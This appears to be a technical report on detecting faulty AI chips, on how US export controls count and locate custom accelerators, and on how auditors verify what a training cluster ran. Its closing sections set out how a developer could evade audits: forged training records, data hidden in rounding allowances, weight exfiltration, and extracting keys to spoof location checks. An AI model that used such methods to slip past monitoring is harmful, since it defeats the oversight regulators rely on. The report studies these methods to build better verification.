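| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 62% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6 | 99.99% |

Meta's figures span the table's whole range, from about one fault per million devices for random bit flips in the past to about one per thousand for silent corruption in today's denser chips. At the higher rate, an operator should assume that every pod contains several bad chips.

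The formula treats chips as independent. If a bad production batch goes into one pod, the faults will cluster there, and other pods will be safer than the table suggests.

Google uses a similar calculation to measure availability. According to *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026), 130 of the 144 blocks in an Ironwood pod should be fully working for 95% of the month. A chip that silently returned wrong numbers would still count as working until a test caught it.

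### Known-answer tests

The simplest check is to run a calculation whose answer is already known. Chip factories test this way, and operators repeat the check in the data centre. Meta's Fleetscanner tests the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, while machines are down for maintenance. Another Meta tool, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days.

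*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine in the Ironwood chip's matrix unit that runs test patterns at the factory, in the data centre before the chip goes into service, and later during operation. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports testing during idle cycles as a new feature of the TPU 8t, though Ironwood's engine seems to do some of this already.

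Known-answer tests miss many faulty chips because a fault may appear only with particular numbers. Lei and colleagues multiplied the same matrices on a GPU with a known fault, scaling the values up or down each time, and found errors only in certain ranges of values. They also trained a small model 50 times on a faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, a tester would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

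In ByteDance's experience, standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. Suppose the operator of the pod in the example above uses such a test to find and replace 40% of the bad chips. Then p falls from 1 in 10,000 to 0.6 in 10,000, and the chance that the pod contains a faulty chip falls only from 62% to 44%.

Chips also develop defects as they age. Of the defects that Zheng and colleagues dated, only a quarter showed up in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared around a year later. Passing a test on delivery is therefore weak evidence that a chip still computes correctly after a year of training models.

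### Repeating the work on a second chip

An operator can repeat a chip's real work on a second chip of the same type instead of guessing which test numbers will trigger a fault. If the two chips run the same program on the same data and get different results, something is wrong with one of them. The software has to be deterministic, which means that engineers fix the order of every addition and every exchange between chips. Zheng and colleagues found that this added less than 0.01% to the time per training step and cut their debugging time by 70%.

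Repeating every computation would double the work, so companies choose what to repeat. When Google trained Gemini 2.5 on TPUs, its system immediately reran any step with suspicious measurements and compared a checksum, a short summary number, from each chip. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it reran about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those reruns revealed real hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. Most alarms were false, but each required only one repeated step, and the system found failing chips within minutes instead of hours. The system misses errors that don't disturb the measurements.

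Meta has described a method without that weakness. It repeats randomly chosen steps on spare machines and stops training if the results differ. But the method needs extra machines and major changes to the training software.

ByteDance reduced the extra computation needed for checking by using calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Lei and colleagues store a short fingerprint of the first result and compare it with the fingerprint of the second. Together with their other checks, this slowed training by 0.86%.

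Their approach usually repeats the work on the same chip, which would miss a fault that gave the same wrong answer both times. In practice, the defects they found were permanent but caused errors only intermittently, so a second attempt often gave a different result. Ironwood's vector unit runs a similar check on itself, repeating a random sample of operations on a neighbouring set of circuits when the chip has spare capacity. Jouppi and colleagues say this has caught defective chips that every other screening method missed, but do not say how many.

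Reruns are poor at finding compiler faults, because two chips running the same wrong program can produce the same wrong result. They sometimes expose software bugs whose effects vary from run to run. One of ByteDance's alarms came from a bug in its training software that had written data in the wrong place. Reruns could also help an outsider check a developer's claims about a training run, as a later section discusses.

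### Comparing chip families

To catch a compiler fault, engineers can run the same model on a different kind of chip with a different compiler and compare the results. Anthropic's short test program worked this way, using an ordinary processor's result as the correct answer. But results from two chips of different families almost never match to the last digit, even when both chips work correctly.

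Two chips can both follow the rules of arithmetic correctly and still give different answers, mainly because of rounding. Between 256 and 512, the bf16 number format can represent only even numbers. If a chip adds 256 + 1, the exact answer, 257, lies halfway between two of these numbers, and the usual rule rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. A chip that adds 1 + 1 first and then adds 256 gets 258.

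A model adds up billions of numbers, and the order of the additions depends on the size of the chip's arithmetic grid, the compiler and how many chips share the work. The network can change the order too. Zheng and colleagues trained the same model over different network layouts and got different losses. Going from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than a faulty GPU had.

Small differences grow when a model writes text. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token may then differ too. If this happened at one token in a thousand, two healthy chips would produce different texts in 63% of 1,000-token answers, even with random choice turned off.

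Engineers test whether two chips agree by giving both the same fixed text and comparing the probabilities each assigns to the next token at every position. Because the text is fixed, a difference at one position doesn't change the text used at later positions.

### Setting a tolerance

The usual way to set a tolerance is to measure how much healthy machines differ. Xia and colleagues trained a small model several times without faults, and the final losses differed by at most 0.000456. They counted an injected fault as damaging if it changed the final loss by more than that. In mid-training, healthy runs differed by up to 0.0093, about 20 times as much. A mid-training check that allowed for this could easily miss the errors in queries and keys, which cause little disturbance at the time but the most lasting damage.

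Tolerances work better in checks closer to the arithmetic. ByteDance uses a checksum for matrix multiplication. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. A checker can get the same totals by multiplying A by the row sums of B, 11 and 15: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty chip returned 54 instead of 50, the second row would add up to 97 instead of 93, which would reveal the error. For 256 by 256 matrices, the check takes about 65,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the full product.

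Because of rounding, the two totals rarely match exactly, so the checker needs a tolerance. Lei and colleagues found that mismatches from rounding alone were much smaller when they added up the results in 32 bits, before the chip shortened them to 16. They could then detect nearly all injected errors about as large as a typical rounding mismatch. With 16-bit totals, errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger to be detected about as reliably.

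ByteDance also compares each chip with others doing the same operation and raises a warning when one chip's result is vastly different, for example by a factor of a million. Of 21 such warnings, 11 led to GPUs with reproducible faults, while three came from the start of training, when values are unusually unstable. ByteDance can use a fairly sensitive tolerance for most suspicious calculations because an exact rerun then shows whether the result was wrong.

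An exact rerun can't settle a disagreement between a TPU and a GPU, so the test has to rely on a tolerance alone to separate correct results from faulty ones. One sound method is to measure the normal spread between the two chip families on many texts, set the limit just above it, and then reintroduce a known bug to check whether the test catches it. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it designed new evaluations to tell working versions from broken ones, but its postmortem gives no thresholds. A test like this should catch a bug that drops the most probable token, but it would probably miss some faulty chips, because one of the GPUs Zheng and colleagues examined was wrong by less than a thousandth.

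Businesses that only buy a model's answers can't see these probabilities unless the provider supplies them, but they can compare platforms. The two TPU faults of 2025 affected Claude when customers bought it directly from Anthropic, but not through Bedrock or Vertex AI. A company that regularly sent the same few thousand questions to Anthropic and to one of the other two platforms, and counted stray characters and code that failed to run, would have had a good chance of noticing the first fault.

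## Counting and locating the chips for governments

A government that wants to know who could train a powerful AI model has to find out who has the chips. The United States needs the same information to enforce its export controls, which aim to keep advanced accelerators away from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. It learns about chips mostly from sales and shipping paperwork, and a cloud provider that builds accelerators for its own use creates much less of this paperwork.

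### What a sale leaves behind

Suppose Nvidia sells 10,000 GPUs to a cloud company in Malaysia. Nvidia issues an invoice and reports the revenue to its investors, and Malaysian customs officers record the shipment. If the sale needs an export licence, Nvidia must tell BIS who will use the chips. Several parties produce these records, so investigators can compare them and look for gaps.

Trade figures have already pointed to a large gap in US export controls. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the US tightened controls on chip exports to China, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Much of the new demand came from data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies.

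If Amazon installs 10,000 Trainium3 chips in its own data centre in Ohio, there is no sales invoice showing a buyer and a price, because Amazon pays its suppliers but nobody buys the finished chips. The chips enter the US from abroad, but customs codes group accelerators with other processors and computers.

| Signal | GPU sold to a cloud company | Custom chip that its designer keeps |
|---|---|---|
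| Sales records | Buyer, quantity and price | Only payments to design partners and suppliers |
| Customs data | Shipment and value, under a broad code | The same for imports, with no later shipment to a buyer |
| Export licences | For some countries, with the end user's name | The same abroad, with exemptions for US companies; none at home |
| Vendor disclosures | Quarterly revenue | Whatever the company chooses to announce |

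The licence signal weakens less than the others because export rules apply when a chip moves, whether or not anyone sells it. They apply to Amazon when it sends Trainium chips to its own data centres abroad. Since November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the US are exempt if someone reports the shipments. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns the monthly reports to the recipient, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns the reporting to the exporter. Amazon is both recipient and exporter when it ships chips to itself.

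For those five countries, BIS may soon have better figures on Amazon's chips than any outside analyst. It gets no such reports for most allied countries, where shipments normally need no licence. Exemptions also leave BIS with fewer records of the chips that companies sell. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the United Arab Emirates government and certain companies there receive advanced chips without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

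Other governments can ask data centres directly about their chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the final rule covers only GPUs, TPUs would show up only in the power figures.

### The measure in the export rules

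US export rules compare chips by *total processing performance* (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set out the current version of the test. A chip's basic step is to multiply two numbers and add a third. TPP is

2 × (trillions of these steps per second) × (bits in each number)

The formula includes a 2 because each step contains two operations. Chip companies already count both in their advertised speeds, so TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits. Ironwood does 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 4,614 × 8 = 36,912. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts.

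The current threshold is a TPP of 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Chips at or above it fall into the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a. A second test covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and high computing power for their area.

| Chip | Advertised speed | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
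|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | 12,600 trillion 4-bit operations a second | 50,400 | 10.5 |
| Ironwood | 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second | 36,912 | 7.7 |
| Trainium3 | 2,520 trillion 8-bit operations a second | 20,160 | 4.2 |

All three chips are far over the threshold, so none of them could go to China without a licence. In January 2026, BIS eased its treatment of some powerful chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule was meant for chips like Nvidia's H200, but Trainium3 also qualifies, with a TPP 4% under the limit and a bandwidth of 4,900 gigabytes per second. Applicants must also show that an independent US laboratory has tested the chip's performance and security, so an application from Amazon would require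 the kind of outside test that Trainium3 has so far lacked.

TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic performance but not how fast it can get data from memory. A June 2026 proposal by Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would also control chips based on the speed of their memory and links (Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). But the memory test counts only DRAM, the type used in high-bandwidth memory. Amazon's Trainium3SR keeps the model in SRAM, so its main advantage would not count under that test, although its arithmetic or links might still bring it under control.

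### What remains when nobody sells the chip

TSMC knows how many wafers it has made of each design, and it makes the chips of all five companies that have their own. A government with access to its order book could count custom chips about as well as GPUs. The public knows much less. For instance, it can't divide Broadcom's 15% share of TSMC's main packaging line between Google, Meta and OpenAI without more information, because that share covers all of Broadcom's customers. The November rule tightens the checks that chip factories and packagers make on designers from restricted countries, but these checks concern who the customer is and don't produce a public count.

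Memory orders are a second way to count chips. Each Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so an order for 14.4 million gigabytes would be enough for 100,000 chips. This method does not work for Trainium3SR, which has no high-bandwidth memory.

Electricity use is the hardest signal to hide, because a data centre needs a grid connection or its own generators, and both usually need permits. But estimating the number of chips from power use takes some guesswork. If an analyst knows that a site draws 100 megawatts and assumes that each accelerator uses between 1 and 2 kilowatts, including its share of host and cooling power, the site would hold between 50,000 and 100,000 chips. Its total TPP would be between 1.0 billion and 5.0 billion, depending on the number of chips and whether they are Trainium3 or TPU 8t.

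Company statements can narrow the range of estimates. Amazon's announcements imply that AWS installs about 6,200 AI chips a day and that about 2,700 of them will be Nvidia GPUs. The other 3,500, or nearly 1.3 million a year, would mostly be Amazon's own chips. But Amazon hasn't said how many belong to each generation, and it aims to give Trainium4 ten times the computing power of Trainium3. Once AWS offers both to customers, the number of chips alone will be a poor measure of total computing power.

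Financial filings are audited, which makes them more reliable than announcements, but they report capital spending on chips together with buildings, land and networks.

### How wrong an estimate of training can be

Even a perfect count of a company's chips would not show how many it used to train a particular model. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

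It is easy to see how an outsider could go wrong. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve, and by the length of the run. Only the speed is public. Here are two sets of assumptions for Trainium3:

| | Larger run | Smaller run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of peak speed | 40% | 30% |
| Length | 90 days | 45 days |
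| Total operations | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |

The totals differ by a factor of 13, and both fit what the public knows about a company that uses more than a million of Amazon's chips. Analysts may also have assumed that a better model needed more computing, but Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

The error matters for regulation because California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and many of the year's strongest models could fall below that threshold. A company also has a reason to prefer a low figure for the operations it used. A regulator that knows only how many chips the company has can't refute that figure, because the chip count gives only an upper limit. To learn what the company actually did, the regulator needs evidence from inside the cluster.

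### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a law that would require exporters to show where their chips are. A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department one year to require location verification for advanced chips going abroad. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026, citing a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips.

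In June 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor, offered a longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It replaced location verification with the broader aim of getting reliable evidence that nobody has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. Exporters could provide that evidence through audits, certificates from the operator, timed signals or other methods that Commerce accepts.

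Several limits in the June text affect custom chips:

- It does not apply to chips inside the United States.
- Commerce may not use it to require a kill switch, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.
- The duties fall on the chip's designer and not on its factory, so they would reach Google and Amazon but not TSMC.

The June text also widened who must supply information. Under the 2025 draft, Commerce could demand details for its chip register only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The June version covers anyone involved in designing, making, securing, selling or exporting the chips. A provider that ships its own accelerators to its own data centres abroad could therefore have to report their location and end user, even if it never needed a licence.

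The House passed its defence bill on July 22 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*), but without chip provisions comparable to the Senate's (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). By November, the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two related bills (The Korea Times, 2026, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*). The AI Overwatch Act, which grew out of Mast's proposal, would restrict exports of advanced chips to China. The Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment there.

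In early December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott became the last leader to approve putting all three bills in the final defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet voted on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures will probably become law. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs it in December, Commerce would have to impose the requirement by the end of 2027.

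### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Timed signals can show that a chip is within a certain distance, because no message can travel faster than light. A trusted *landmark* server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and the time taken.

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The message has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark is in nearby Singapore. A reply after 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. Shenzhen, in China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or 17 by a direct radio link at the full speed of light.

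A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be busy or the signal may have taken a detour. Signing time also makes the distance estimate less precise, since 5 milliseconds of signing looks the same as 500 kilometres of distance. Operators need landmarks close to the data centres to get a useful answer.

Smugglers can't shorten the delay by relaying messages through Johor, because the relay only adds distance. They could try to extract the chip's key and leave a cheap computer in Johor to answer in its place. TEE.fail extracted similar keys from Intel and AMD processors using physical access, which a smuggler also has.

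For custom chips, it also matters which part signs the reply, because the test locates only that part. If an Amazon Nitro card signed for a Trainium server, someone could leave the card in place and move the accelerators undetected, unless the card's report also identified them. Google or Amazon would write the firmware and hold the keys, so the test can expose a thief or a dishonest customer but gives little protection against the company itself.

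Nvidia has started this kind of tracking before the law requires it. In late 2026, it announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the US to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can track the location of Nvidia's processors for US government audits, according to Eastland. An industry group that included Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

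### Accepting the operator's word

The 2025 draft offered companies that run their own chips a simpler option. A US-headquartered company or its subsidiary could periodically certify that all its chips were accounted for, if Commerce first determined that the company kept "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of them. Huizenga's version kept this option, added repair and disposal to what the company must control, and let Commerce approve other reliable entities to certify.

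The route suits custom chips well. Google and Amazon schedule work on their chips all day, so they would notice quickly if 500 disappeared. Few outsiders handle the chips, and a stolen TPU is of little use without Google's software and matching servers. An auditor could check one company's inventory instead of sending signals to a million devices. The certificate also avoids adding location firmware to every chip, which attackers could exploit.

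On the other hand, the company under inspection would be certifying itself. If Amazon reported 90,000 chips in a country and had 100,000 there, a certificate alone would not reveal the difference. The draft doesn't define "sufficiently secure", and Commerce would have to judge security largely from the company's own documents. Insiders are also a risk. A Google engineer copied confidential TPU files for almost a year without being caught. Nvidia might also object that its customers have to run tracking software while its largest competitors only have to sign a form.

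The certificate is a reasonable substitute for timed signals against smuggling, because a cloud provider loses money when its chips go missing. It is much weaker as a count, because running a data centre gives a company no reason to give a government an accurate total. Commerce could fix much of this by combining certificates with surprise inspections of randomly chosen sites. If a company hid 10% of its servers evenly across all its sites, counting every server at one site would expose the shortfall. Both versions of the bill list on-site audits as an option and let Commerce verify locations itself.

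Mast's proposal would create a stronger incentive to count. It would exempt "trusted United States persons" from some licence requirements for chips that they continue to own and control. To qualify, a company would need annual audits or attestations and could not place most of its total TPP outside the US. To prove that it met this limit, it would have to count its custom chips as well as its GPUs. For example, a provider with 300,000 Trainium3 chips in the US would have a TPP of 6.0 billion there. If it also had 160,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs abroad, with a TPP of about 40,000 each, its foreign total would be 6.4 billion, and it would fail the test even though 65% of its chips were in the US.

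### Renting chips to foreign users

A chip can be where its owner says it is while being used remotely by a company that could not legally buy it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies could therefore rent access to chips they were not allowed to buy.

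The November 2026 rule is meant to end this. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies that are based in China or another restricted country, or whose parent company is. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA. Only 239 TPU 8t chips, 326 Ironwoods or 596 Trainium3s would exceed the limit. A Chinese company that rented four of Amazon's 144-chip UltraServers would stay just under the limit, at 11.6 million TPP, if no other restricted customer used the site. Linked data centres, which share work over a network, count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting an order between them.

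The limit restricts computing capacity but not how long the chips run. At full speed for a year, those four UltraServers could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though real training would achieve perhaps half of that or less. That is still a serious amount of computing if leading models need less than 10²⁶, so Kaplan's statement weakens the case that everything under the limit is harmless.

The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If an operator starts using them to serve a restricted company above the limit, it then needs permission (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

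This shifts attention from the chip to the customer, which helps with hardware that nobody sells. A provider has to know who its tenants are and who owns them, and BIS can ask for those records whether the tenant uses a TPU or a GPU. But one check works less well for custom chips. A GPU supplier has to ask the data centre about its customers, and Katten explains that if the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier is presumed under the rule to know of a forbidden use. When Google sends TPUs to its own data centre abroad, it is both the supplier asking and the data centre answering.

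Chips in the US appear to be outside the rule because they never cross a border. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce require licences for remote access itself, and the AI Overwatch Act has similar language for data centres overseas. According to WilmerHale, BIS lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it once doubted that it already had the power to regulate rentals. BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these arrangements. Cloud companies that relied on its earlier advice could challenge that position in court.

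### When outsiders buy the chips

Google has begun selling TPU systems to selected customers, and Amazon plans to sell Trainium from late 2027. These sales create some of the missing records. Alphabet already reports TPU revenue, buyers will have invoices, and shipments to a foreign customer will go through customs under the buyer's name. Once prices are public, analysts can divide revenue by price to estimate the number sold, as they do for Nvidia, but the estimate won't include the chips that Google and Amazon keep.

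Selling chips also creates a smuggling risk that in-house use mostly avoids. A buyer can resell a chip or go bankrupt, and Amazon can't certify control over hardware that somebody else runs. Even American companies could end up sharing responsibility, as with Google's TPUs in Oracle's data centres. Under Huizenga's text, the certifying company is expected to control operation, repair and disposal, but in that arrangement, possibly no single company would control all three.

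The date a chip was first marketed could decide whether it can be exported to China. Mast's June text would ban exports to China of any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more that was "first marketed for sale after January 1, 2026". Amazon began renting out Trainium3 in December 2025 but had not offered the chip itself for sale. If renting counts as marketing, Trainium3 would fall below the 21,000 limit for older chips, and Congress would review each export licence. If it doesn't, the ban would apply.

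## Proving to an outsider what a cluster has run

A developer who tells a regulator that "this cluster trained only this model" is making two claims: that the training run it describes produced the model, and that the chips did nothing else. Counting chips can't verify either claim, so the regulator wants evidence of what the cluster did. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat verifying these claims as separate problems, and a method that verifies one may provide no evidence for the other. They describe six ways to gather evidence, but expect that a determined cheat could get around the technical ones until engineers have developed them much further.

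### Signed logs from the chips

A chip that can sign a report about its firmware could also sign a record of each job it runs. The record would hold fingerprints of the code, the data, the starting weights and the finished weights. An auditor could follow these records back from the finished model to the start of training without seeing the weights.

To show that the chips did nothing else, the developer also has to prove that no records are missing. It would help if each chip numbered its records with a counter that can only go up. If the developer then hands over records 1 to 411 and 413 to 900, the auditor knows that record 412 is missing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such counters among the components that chips would need. The firmware would also have to block any job that isn't recorded, and secure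 boot would have to stop anyone from replacing that firmware.

The auditor has to trust the chip's circuits, firmware and signing key. Baker and colleagues think this method could give the clearest view of a chip's work but has the hardest security problems to solve, because the same chip does the work and produces the evidence of it. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

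Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are building early versions of software that records how a model was trained and relies on protected host processors, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates signed evidence about whole training runs as still needing research, largely because protection on GPUs has been limited to small jobs.

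On a custom chip, the value of the signature depends on who trained the model. If Google trains Gemini on TPUs, Google signs a statement about itself. If Anthropic trains on Trainium, the signature comes from a different company, Amazon, but Anthropic is one of Amazon's very large customers.

### Re-running a sample of the training

An auditor can avoid trusting the developer's chips by repeating some of the work.

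1. During training, the developer regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of everything needed to continue: the weights, the running averages that guide their adjustment, the random-number settings and the position in the data.
2. The developer sends the auditor a fingerprint of the whole series, so it can't change a checkpoint later.
3. Only then does the auditor draw some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two checkpoints.
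4. The auditor loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

If the developer falsified a share s of the segments and the auditor re-runs k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k

With 1% of segments falsified and 300 re-run, that is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Share of segments falsified | 30 re-run | 300 re-run | 3,000 re-run |
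|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

The length of the training run hardly affects these figures, so the method suits very large runs. It also suits rules based on the amount of computing used, because a developer that faked 1% of a run of 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations would free up only 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations for secret work, far below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law.

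Sampling is much less likely to catch a small change in one place, such as a few training steps that plant a back door in the model. If a run has 10,000 segments and one is false, an auditor who re-runs 300 has a 3% chance of checking the false one. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies sampling to cryptographic proofs about a model's answers, points out that a stronger proof for each piece does not help if the auditor never picks the bad piece.

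Saving checkpoints more often takes more storage but leaves the auditor less training to repeat. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights takes about 12 terabytes, if each weight and each of its two running averages takes 4 bytes. Saving 10,000 checkpoints takes 120 petabytes, and an auditor who re-runs 300 of the segments between them repeats 3% of the training. With only 1,000 checkpoints, storage falls to 12 petabytes, but re-running 300 segments repeats 30%. Even to repeat 3%, an auditor with a hundredth of the developer's chips would need three times as long as the original run.

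In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by drawing the segments to check after each pass through the data and letting the trainer delete the rest. But if the total number of draws is fixed, a trainer who counts them can cheat after the last one without being caught. They tested the system only on models with up to 500,000 weights, which are tiny by current standards.

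Their experiments also show why the auditor has to repeat the work instead of only checking the developer's logs. They trained a detector to spot unusual statistics in training records. It caught strong tampering, but fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics looked as normal as honest ones.

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested the method on a language model with 7 billion weights. They trained it for 100 steps and planted a false loss figure at step 19, a false report of how much the weights had changed at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. A random audit of ten steps caught the fault at step 35, where the recorded change was zero and the re-run gave about 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two steps caught those faults too.

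Xia and colleagues require the re-run to match the record exactly. Where earlier systems accepted small differences, attackers have beaten them by forging training records with less computation than honest training takes. But making the arithmetic exactly repeatable slowed training on the 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, while recording the fingerprints added less than 1%. The slowdown was negligible when Zheng and colleagues made training repeatable to find faulty GPUs, so it probably depends a lot on the software.

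The auditor also needs a secure place to re-run the work, since the checkpoints contain the developer's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls a data centre that every party trusts "a tall order". *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by re-running small blocks of the model inside a protected area of an ordinary processor at the provider's own site. The auditor learns only whether the results match, but has to trust the processor's maker. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail are a serious problem because the provider controls the building.

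A successful audit shows that the chosen segments agree with the developer's records, but not whether the same chips also trained a second model.

### Watching the wires and the power

An auditor can look for undeclared work by monitoring what enters and leaves the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on every connection between a data centre's chips and the outside world. The device fingerprints all the traffic and sends the auditor only the fingerprints. Later the auditor picks some at random, and the developer has to produce the matching data and show in a secure facility that its declared work created it.

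The device also has to stop the developer from hiding messages in the traffic. It sends packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries no information, and overwrites spare fields in each packet with random numbers. It makes these by combining a number from each side, so neither side can choose the result. If the developer commits to 1011 and the auditor to 0110, the device compares them digit by digit and writes 1 wherever they differ, giving 1101. Optical splitters let each side see what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

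The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Checks that re-run a model's answers usually allow for small rounding differences, and a developer could use that allowance to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. In the worst case, with every chip busy and every answer carrying hidden data, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days.

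Nobody has built a demonstration device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect one to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre connection carries 100 gigabits. The auditor would also have to be sure that no other cable or radio link left the building.

This device would catch the results of secret training as they leave, but not the training itself. Power meters could show that the chips were busy. Ansari considers them ready for rough checks and cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and processor data. The users in that test were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software on people trying to disguise their work.

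Baker and colleagues propose *compute accounting*, which means checking whether the declared work explains all the time and power that the cluster used. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 Trainium3 chips for 90 days and declares a training run of 5.9 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 30% of what the chips could do at peak speed, and the developer says its software could not do better. If the chips could really have reached 40%, the cluster could have run another 2.0 × 10²⁶ undeclared operations, twice the California threshold. An auditor could ask other large users what Nvidia's GPUs normally achieve in training, but the people who know this for Trainium3 are mostly at Amazon and Anthropic.

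Another option is to make the cluster unsuitable for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. At Cankaya and colleagues' estimates of 2,000 tokens a second per chip and 200 bytes per token, such a group would need to send about 51 megabytes a second to answer users. At that speed, sending one set of training adjustments for a trillion weights, at 2 bytes each, would take about 11 hours.

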